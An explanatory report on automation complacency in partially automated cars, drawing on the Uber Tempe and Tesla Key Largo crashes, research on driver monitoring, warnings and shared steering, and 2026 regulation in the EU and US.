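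In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the failure rate, so researchers can calculate how often an operator should check the automation. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson did this for the simulated cockpit. They estimated how performance on each task depended on how often people looked at it, and concluded that the best strategy was to look at the automated gauges about every 4.3 seconds, regardless of how reliable the automation was.

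That last result arises because Bagheri and Jamieson scored each job by the share of failures that people missed, so missing two out of two counted as much as missing seven out of seven. In the formula above, seven misses count three and a half times as much as two, and rarer failures justify less checking. Bagheri and Jamieson used the share because they had told participants that all three jobs were equally important, but a driver would care about the number of crashes.

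They then compared this standard with the eye movements of 24 people. Those with steady, highly reliable automation looked at the gauges too seldom, which fits complacency. But after about half an hour they began to look more often, whereas complacency should have grown with experience. By the eighth of twelve ten-minute blocks, they were checking about as well as the other groups. They still caught fewer failures, so some of their misses may have come from looking at a gauge without taking it in.

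Bagheri and Jamieson also suggest a simpler reason for the early lack of checking. Everyone had to look equally often to catch a given share of the failures, but people with more reliable automation found a failure less often when they looked, so they got less reward for the same work.

### Who answered for the Tempe crash?

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Herzberg's death. The company had settled with members of her family within two weeks of the crash. In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

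The NTSB had also given Vasquez's role more weight than Uber's, naming her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. Green finds this astonishing, because the NTSB accepted in the same investigation that people are generally bad at watching reliable automation. He argues that if most people would have stopped watching, her inattention resulted from how Uber had set up the job.

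Green suspects that investigators tend to pick the last human action before the crash as its cause. NHTSA did something similar when it attributed the "critical reason" for 94% of crashes to drivers, though it warned that this didn't mean the drivers were at fault. Green also cites a review of 27 accidents, 26 of which the NTSB had attributed to a human cause. That figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, since almost every accident involves someone who could have acted differently.

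*Perspectives on Human Error* describes the same habit in the 1940s, when investigators blamed military pilots for crashes because other pilots had flown the same aircraft safely. In 1947, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied what pilots did in the cockpit and showed how the instruments and controls led them into mistakes.

The NTSB's position isn't contradictory, though, because typical behavior, such as speeding, can still cause crashes. The NTSB's handling of Uber is harder to reconcile with its report on the Culver City crash, which included the design of Tesla's Autopilot in the probable cause along with the driver's inattention. Uber's staffing and oversight seem at least as important as Autopilot's design.

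Green goes too far in the other direction. He concludes that Vasquez's looking away had no effect on the outcome, but an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. He also says she could expect the car to ask her to take over in time, as a Level 3 car should, but the job of Uber's operators was to catch mistakes that the software didn't notice.

Her behaviour wasn't inevitable either. In Volvo's experiments, 72% of the drivers whose car didn't brake still avoided the obstacle. The research on vigilance is a good excuse for an operator whose mind wanders after an hour of empty road, but a much weaker one for an operator who started streaming a talent show before the car reached a public road.

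The threat of prosecution may also do little to keep the next operator watching. In the middle row of the table, the driver's own share of the loss would have to rise from $100,000 to $400,000 before checking was worthwhile for her. If she thinks the car will never fail, no penalty that depends on a crash will give her a reason to check.

### A jury divides the responsibility

In August 2025, a jury in Miami had to divide responsibility for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, between a driver and a manufacturer. George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. He testified that he had expected Autopilot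 to help him if he made a mistake.

The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver admits he wasn't looking and was pressing the accelerator. This could improve safety, because a manufacturer that pays part of the damages has more reason to find out how often its system fails. But the verdict doesn't bind juries in other cases, and it doesn't establish that Autopilot made McGee complacent, since he might have reached for his phone in any car.

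### Cause, prevention and blame

People arguing about these crashes often confuse what caused the crash, who could have prevented it most easily, and who deserves blame, although the answers can involve different people.

The Tempe crash had many causes, in the sense that it probably wouldn't have happened without them. They include Vasquez looking down, software that repeatedly discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, and Herzberg's decision to cross. Which of these an investigator calls the probable cause depends on what the investigator wants to change. American law partly separates that choice from liability, since courts can't use the NTSB's reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

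Green thinks Herzberg was better placed than Vasquez to prevent the crash, because Herzberg could see the headlights and wait as long as she liked. He is probably right about that one crossing. But Uber was sending cars past thousands of pedestrians and couldn't count on every one of them to wait. It could have kept a second operator in each car or reviewed its videos.

Uber could also have tested its software in a lower, lighter car. Green cites estimates that a pedestrian hit by an SUV or similar vehicle is 50% to 340% more likely to die than one hit by an ordinary car. Nobody can say, however, whether Herzberg would have survived.

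Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work as people imagine it from work as people do it. Uber wrote its procedures for an operator who watched the road for hours, and managers could have seen from the company's own cameras how far the real work differed. Uber was therefore the party that could most easily prevent such crashes in general, even if looking up would have taken Vasquez almost no effort on the night.

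Blame depends on what people knew and what anyone could fairly expect of them. Vasquez knew that she wasn't supposed to use her phone, and she could have avoided the crash by putting it away, which is much easier than staying perfectly alert for hours. Uber's executives had received a warning about poorly trained operators five days before the crash. Even if they deserve more blame than they got, Vasquez doesn't necessarily deserve less. Blame isn't a fixed total to be divided, unlike the damages in the Florida verdict, where the jury's shares had to add up to 100%.

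## What keeps supervisors attentive, and how well does it work?

Uber recorded video of its operators, which managers could have watched. Private owners have no manager, so manufacturers install driver monitoring systems, which use steering force, gaze or head position to infer whether the driver is paying attention, and issue warnings if not. Other remedies change the driver's job, for instance by keeping the driver's hands busy or occasionally returning control to the driver.

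Some of these remedies get people to look at the road more without making them quicker to act, while at least one seems to make them quicker to act without getting them to look more.

### What the sensors miss

The older kind of monitoring measures the turning force a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. If the sensor registers none for a while, the car prompts the driver to hold the wheel. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied Teslas that relied on this method alone. Their drivers had to move the wheel slightly because the sensor couldn't register a resting hand. Some other cars have touch sensors, which avoid that problem.

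Neither sensor measures where the driver is looking, and drivers can also cheat by hanging a weight on the wheel. In 2017 the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find a better way to monitor drivers than steering force, and by March 2026 it considered the responses of five acceptable.

A camera gives more direct evidence. Software estimates which way the driver's eyes or head are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen or the central screen. But Ford's camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't see anything held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. In the test after the Philadelphia crash, the software therefore misclassified a look at a phone held there as a look at the road, although it correctly classified a look at the dashboard just below the windscreen.

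To solve this, the system would have to detect the phone itself. Better eye tracking wouldn't help, because the phone and the road lie in the same direction. Even a perfect camera couldn't detect whether a driver was taking in what she saw. The Volvo test-track drivers who hit an obstacle, for example, were facing it.

### The last five seconds in San Antonio

Ford's system warned drivers who looked away from the road for five seconds straight. Normally, any glance at the road, however short, reset the count. The table shows where the San Antonio driver looked in the last five seconds, according to the NTSB, with distances calculated from his speed of 74.7 miles an hour.

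| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda at the start | Ford's count at the end | Total time away so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 167 m | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 | Road | 0.4 s | 120 m | 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 107 m | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 | Road | 0.4 s | 53 m | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 40 m | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
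| 0.2 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m | 0 | 4.0 s |

Ford's count never exceeded 1.6 seconds, about a third of the count that triggers a warning. Each look at the screen was also shorter than two seconds, the recommended limit in NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car devices.

The first glance at the road was probably his last chance to stop. When the glance ended, he had 3.2 seconds left, and full braking needed about two. But during the 0.4-second glance, the Honda would have grown by only about an eighth in his view, which gave him little sign that it wasn't moving.

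Short glances do have an advantage. Suppose a hazard appears at a random moment in those five seconds, and the driver recognises it as soon as he next looks at the road. His pattern of glances would delay his reaction by 0.55 seconds on average, while a single four-second look at the screen would delay it by 1.6. The single look could also delay him by as much as four seconds, which matters because crashes tend to come from unusually slow reactions rather than typical ones. Average glance length can therefore be misleading. In simulator data on glances at an in-car display, the average and the longest glances could lead to different conclusions about safety.

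If 0.4 seconds is too short to recognise a stopped car, though, he was in effect looking away for the whole five seconds.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. The system has to warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a stretch, or for a total of ten seconds within thirty. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count.

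The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, well over the limit, but the ten-second rule might not have caught him in time. The estimate seems to combine the four seconds in the table with two earlier looks away of five to eight seconds each, which set off warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. If he never looked at the road for two seconds between those two looks, the count would have reached ten at least eight seconds before impact. If he did, the count would have restarted and might have reached ten too late for him to stop.

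The three-second limit would have warned him two to five seconds sooner during the second of those looks. That might not have helped either. He got a warning eight seconds before the crash, when he still had time to stop, and within three seconds he was looking at the screen again. The best argument for Euro NCAP's rule is that it stops a driver from resetting the system with a brief glance.

Research on ordinary driving gives limited support to counting glances away from the road together. In one set of recordings, the length of a single glance away was the best predictor of crashes and near-crashes, and adding the total time away didn't improve the prediction. In another analysis, a combination of three glance measures predicted these events best. Timing also matters, since a two-second glance is far more dangerous if the car in front brakes during it.

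### Warnings and lockouts

Warnings are effective at getting drivers to do exactly what they are told. Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla for a month. When the car detected no hands on the wheel, it flashed a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the car added one beep, then two, and finally a continuous tone while it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

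The drivers covered over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Autopilot locked them out only 16 times, or about once for every 240 warnings.

Over the month, the drivers responded to warnings faster and let fewer of them escalate. But they spent more time looking away and doing other things, and they set off more first warnings. They had apparently learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings escalated. IIHS president David Harkey complained that such systems train people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

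Nobody in the study drove without warnings, so the drivers might have looked away even more without them. The study also had only sixteen lockouts, too few to show whether people are more careful after one. Mueller and colleagues see some hope in the results, because drivers who learn a system's limits this precisely could presumably learn stricter ones. Regular users find the first warnings only mildly annoying and dislike lockouts much more, so locking drivers out sooner might work better than making the warnings louder.

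Manufacturers have tolerated a lot of inattention. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, worked out from owners' videos that a Tesla of around 2017 locked the driver out 30 seconds after the first warning. A car at 110 kilometres an hour travels more than 900 metres in that time. Infiniti's system at the time appeared not to react to an inattentive driver.

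### A hand on the wheel

Keeping a hand on the wheel can improve people's responses without getting them to look at the road. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020), 91 students each spent less than three minutes in a desktop driving simulator, with a memory task on a laptop beside it. A fallen tree appeared in the lane after one minute and a stalled motorcycle after two. Twenty-six of the students were supervising automation, which drove the car straight at both obstacles.

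Students with their hands off the wheel failed to respond to 12 of 26 obstacles (46%), while those with one hand on it failed to respond to 4 of 26 (15%), even though both groups were looking away about three-quarters of the time. The groups differed only in their response to the tree, which 10 of the 13 hands-off students missed, compared with 2 of the 13 others. Only two students in each group then failed to respond to the motorcycle, probably because the rest had learned from the tree what to expect.

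On Volvo's test track, reminders to hold the wheel had no such benefit, and slightly more of the drivers who received them crashed. The results may differ because some of the Volvo drivers expected the car to deal with the obstacle, and a hand on the wheel wouldn't change that expectation. Many of them had already seen the obstacle or were facing it, whereas a student looking up from a laptop could start steering at once if a hand was already on the wheel. The students had also spent only a minute with the automation, and some of those with their hands off the wheel may have been unsure whether they were allowed to steer.

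### Sharing the steering

With most partial automation, either the driver or the car is steering at any moment. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) calls this traded control and debates whether shared control would be better. With shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel the automation's steering and correct it without switching the automation off.

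The NTSB favours a version in which the car gives way more easily when the driver steers. The car then keeps to the middle of its lane less precisely, and the NTSB cites research in which this made drivers more engaged because they could feel that the steering was imperfect. The designer Donald Norman has suggested that a car could feel loose and wobbly to its driver while controlling itself precisely. This might keep people alert, but some would probably switch the automation off.

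There is less evidence that shared steering helps drivers catch failures. De Winter and a colleague concluded in 2011 that it improves performance only slightly compared with manual driving, though its defenders reply that it is meant to keep people involved. Continuous help with steering can also make drivers complacent, which becomes apparent when the help stops. Few experiments have directly compared shared and traded control.

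*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 drivers overtaking traffic in a simulator. During every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. But the study was mainly designed to measure how much control and responsibility people felt. The drivers had little chance to become complacent, because they had been told that the car might cause a collision and then saw it steer towards one on every automated drive.

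### Giving back control at intervals

A car could also return control to the driver from time to time. In the simulated cockpit, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people monitored the automation better after performing the automated task themselves for a while. Their detection improved without any change to the display or the warnings.

The timing of these handovers affects performance. Cabrall and colleagues describe an experiment in which people switched between manual and automated control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Shorter cycles improved performance, but people had to work harder and prioritize one task over the others. In a driving simulator, Merat's team found that people controlled the car better when control returned to them on a fixed schedule than when it returned because they had been looking away.

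This is a problem for any system that responds to inattention by returning control to the driver, since it does so when the driver is least ready. Returning control on a fixed schedule avoids this, but many owners bought the automation so they wouldn't have to steer on an empty motorway, and would resent having to do it for a few minutes of every half hour.

### Training, partners and displays of uncertainty

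According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, both individuals and teams are prone to automation bias, and training and instructions do not prevent it. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, however, training people about automation bias reduced their errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not their errors of omission, such as waiting for a warning that never comes.

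The results for drivers are similar. On Volvo's test track, drivers who had half an hour of training were about as likely to crash as those who read a manual. Drivers in Mueller's study had an hour and a half of training, most of it on the road, and still set off a warning every three miles. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in any of the partial automation crashes it had investigated.

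Knowledge seems to help when people don't know where a system will fail, as the experiments with adaptive cruise control and the simulated cockpit suggest. So training may help a driver who believes her car can handle roadworks, but it probably does less for one who knows it can't and has got used to looking away from the road.

Skitka's team also compared people working alone with two-person crews and found that the crews made both kinds of error just as often. This is discouraging for companies that expect a second operator in a test car to catch twice as much. A colleague might still stop an operator from streaming a show, but the experiment didn't test this. The evidence for that benefit is mostly anecdotal, such as the accounts of the two former Uber operators.

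A display of the automation's uncertainty works differently. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues showed some drivers in a simulator how confident the automation was in its ability to keep driving in snow. Those drivers took over faster than the others when they needed to, but also spent more time looking away from the road. That may be a sensible way to divide attention if the display is reliable.

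However, such a display can only show uncertainty that the software registers. Uber's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg for several seconds, and a loud enough signal of that uncertainty might have made Vasquez look up. Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed, so it would have had no uncertainty to display in San Antonio.

### The rules in late 2026

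The European Union has required distraction warning systems in new car models since 2024, and the requirement was due to cover all new cars from July 2026. The systems must monitor the driver's gaze during both manual driving and partial automation. Euro NCAP's tests go further. They are voluntary, but a manufacturer must meet their requirements to get a top rating.

Driver-assistance systems also come under UN Regulation 171. In April 2026 the Netherlands used it to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Popa reports that the Dutch regulator sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that an EU committee could now allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on this one national approval.

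Germany's transport minister, by contrast, backed fast approval across the EU in October, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026). The committee's meeting was then postponed to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote at that meeting as possible. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission wants safety-related changes before it approves the system.

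Tesla has already renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The new name may give buyers a more realistic idea of what the system can do, since "Autopilot" misled more people than other names did in the telephone survey.

When the NTSB reported in March 2026, the United States had no federal standard for driver monitoring and no comprehensive guidelines for designing Level 2 systems. All four versions of the US Department of Transportation's policy on automated vehicles cover only Levels 3 to 5. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances and can distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars.

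The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop monitoring standards together. NHTSA later told investigators that SAE had shown little interest, but that NHTSA knew enough to write standards alone. NHTSA presented some early research results in November 2025.

Some manufacturers have been asking less of their drivers. Ford dropped the hands-on requirement for BlueCruise on mapped motorways and relies on the camera there. This is reasonable if looking at the road is what matters, but less so if a hand on the wheel speeds up the response, as it did for Cabrall's students. Elon Musk went further in December 2025, saying that Tesla's latest software would let drivers text at the wheel, depending on the traffic around them, but a driver who is texting isn't supervising the car in any traffic.

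### Should anyone have this job?

Banks and colleagues, who filmed Tesla drivers on public roads in Warwickshire, concluded that people should either drive or have no part in controlling the car. They defined driving as handling at least the steering or the speed, so their recommendation would allow cruise control but rule out Level 2, which automates both.

Avoiding the supervisory role is an unusual recommendation. In Cabrall and colleagues' survey of influential research on keeping supervisors engaged, fewer than about 5% of the studies proposed it, while around 70% or more proposed designs that better support the supervisor's understanding. But people who study how to improve supervision are unlikely to recommend abolishing it, so the survey is weak evidence about which approach is better.

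The case for abolishing Level 2 in private cars is fairly strong. None of the remedies reliably gets drivers both to watch the road and to act in time. The best crash data so far, from early Nissan and BMW systems, show no safety benefit. Drivers would mainly lose convenience, unless newer systems turn out to prevent many more crashes. A milder option is to restrict partial automation to roads that suit it, as Ford does with hands-free BlueCruise, but both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened on such roads.

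Another possibility is to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the automation intervenes only when needed, as automatic emergency braking already does. In a more ambitious version, which Cabrall and colleagues tested on 51 of their students, the car took over when the driver looked away for too long.

| | Time spent looking away | What happened at the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising automation (26 students) | 75% | No response to 16 of 52 |
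| Driving with automated backup (51 students) | 54% | Didn't notice or try to avoid 3 of 102, but hit 45 |
| Driving with no automation (12 students) | 53% | Hit 0 of 24 |

The students with backup were much more engaged than those supervising, but they still hit 45 obstacles. In 19 of those collisions, the driver was trying to steer clear but couldn't get control back from the car. Faults in the experimental system caused another 18. The students with no automation hit nothing and looked away no more than those with backup, so this experiment is better evidence for letting people drive than for this backup.

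Some of the students weren't told they had a backup, in the hope that they wouldn't rely on it. They performed no differently from the others, though the drive was short. Manufacturers would find it hard to hide a backup from people who had bought the system.

Abolishing the role is harder for test cars, because someone has to catch the mistakes of unfinished software. A company could move that person to an office, but the job would be at least as difficult, because a remote operator would have Vasquez's task without feeling the car move and would see the video late. At the speed of the Tempe crash, a car travels about ten metres during a half-second delay, and even an attentive operator in the car would have had at best about two seconds to spare. The company would also be tempted to give each person several cars to watch.

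At driverless taxi companies such as Waymo, the car drives itself and contacts remote staff when it is stuck, so they answer questions instead of watching for rare failures. This avoids most of the vigilance problem, but only if the software can detect when it needs help and keep the car safe until someone answers. Uber's software first planned to avoid Herzberg 1.5 seconds before the car hit her, which would have left a remote helper no time to act.
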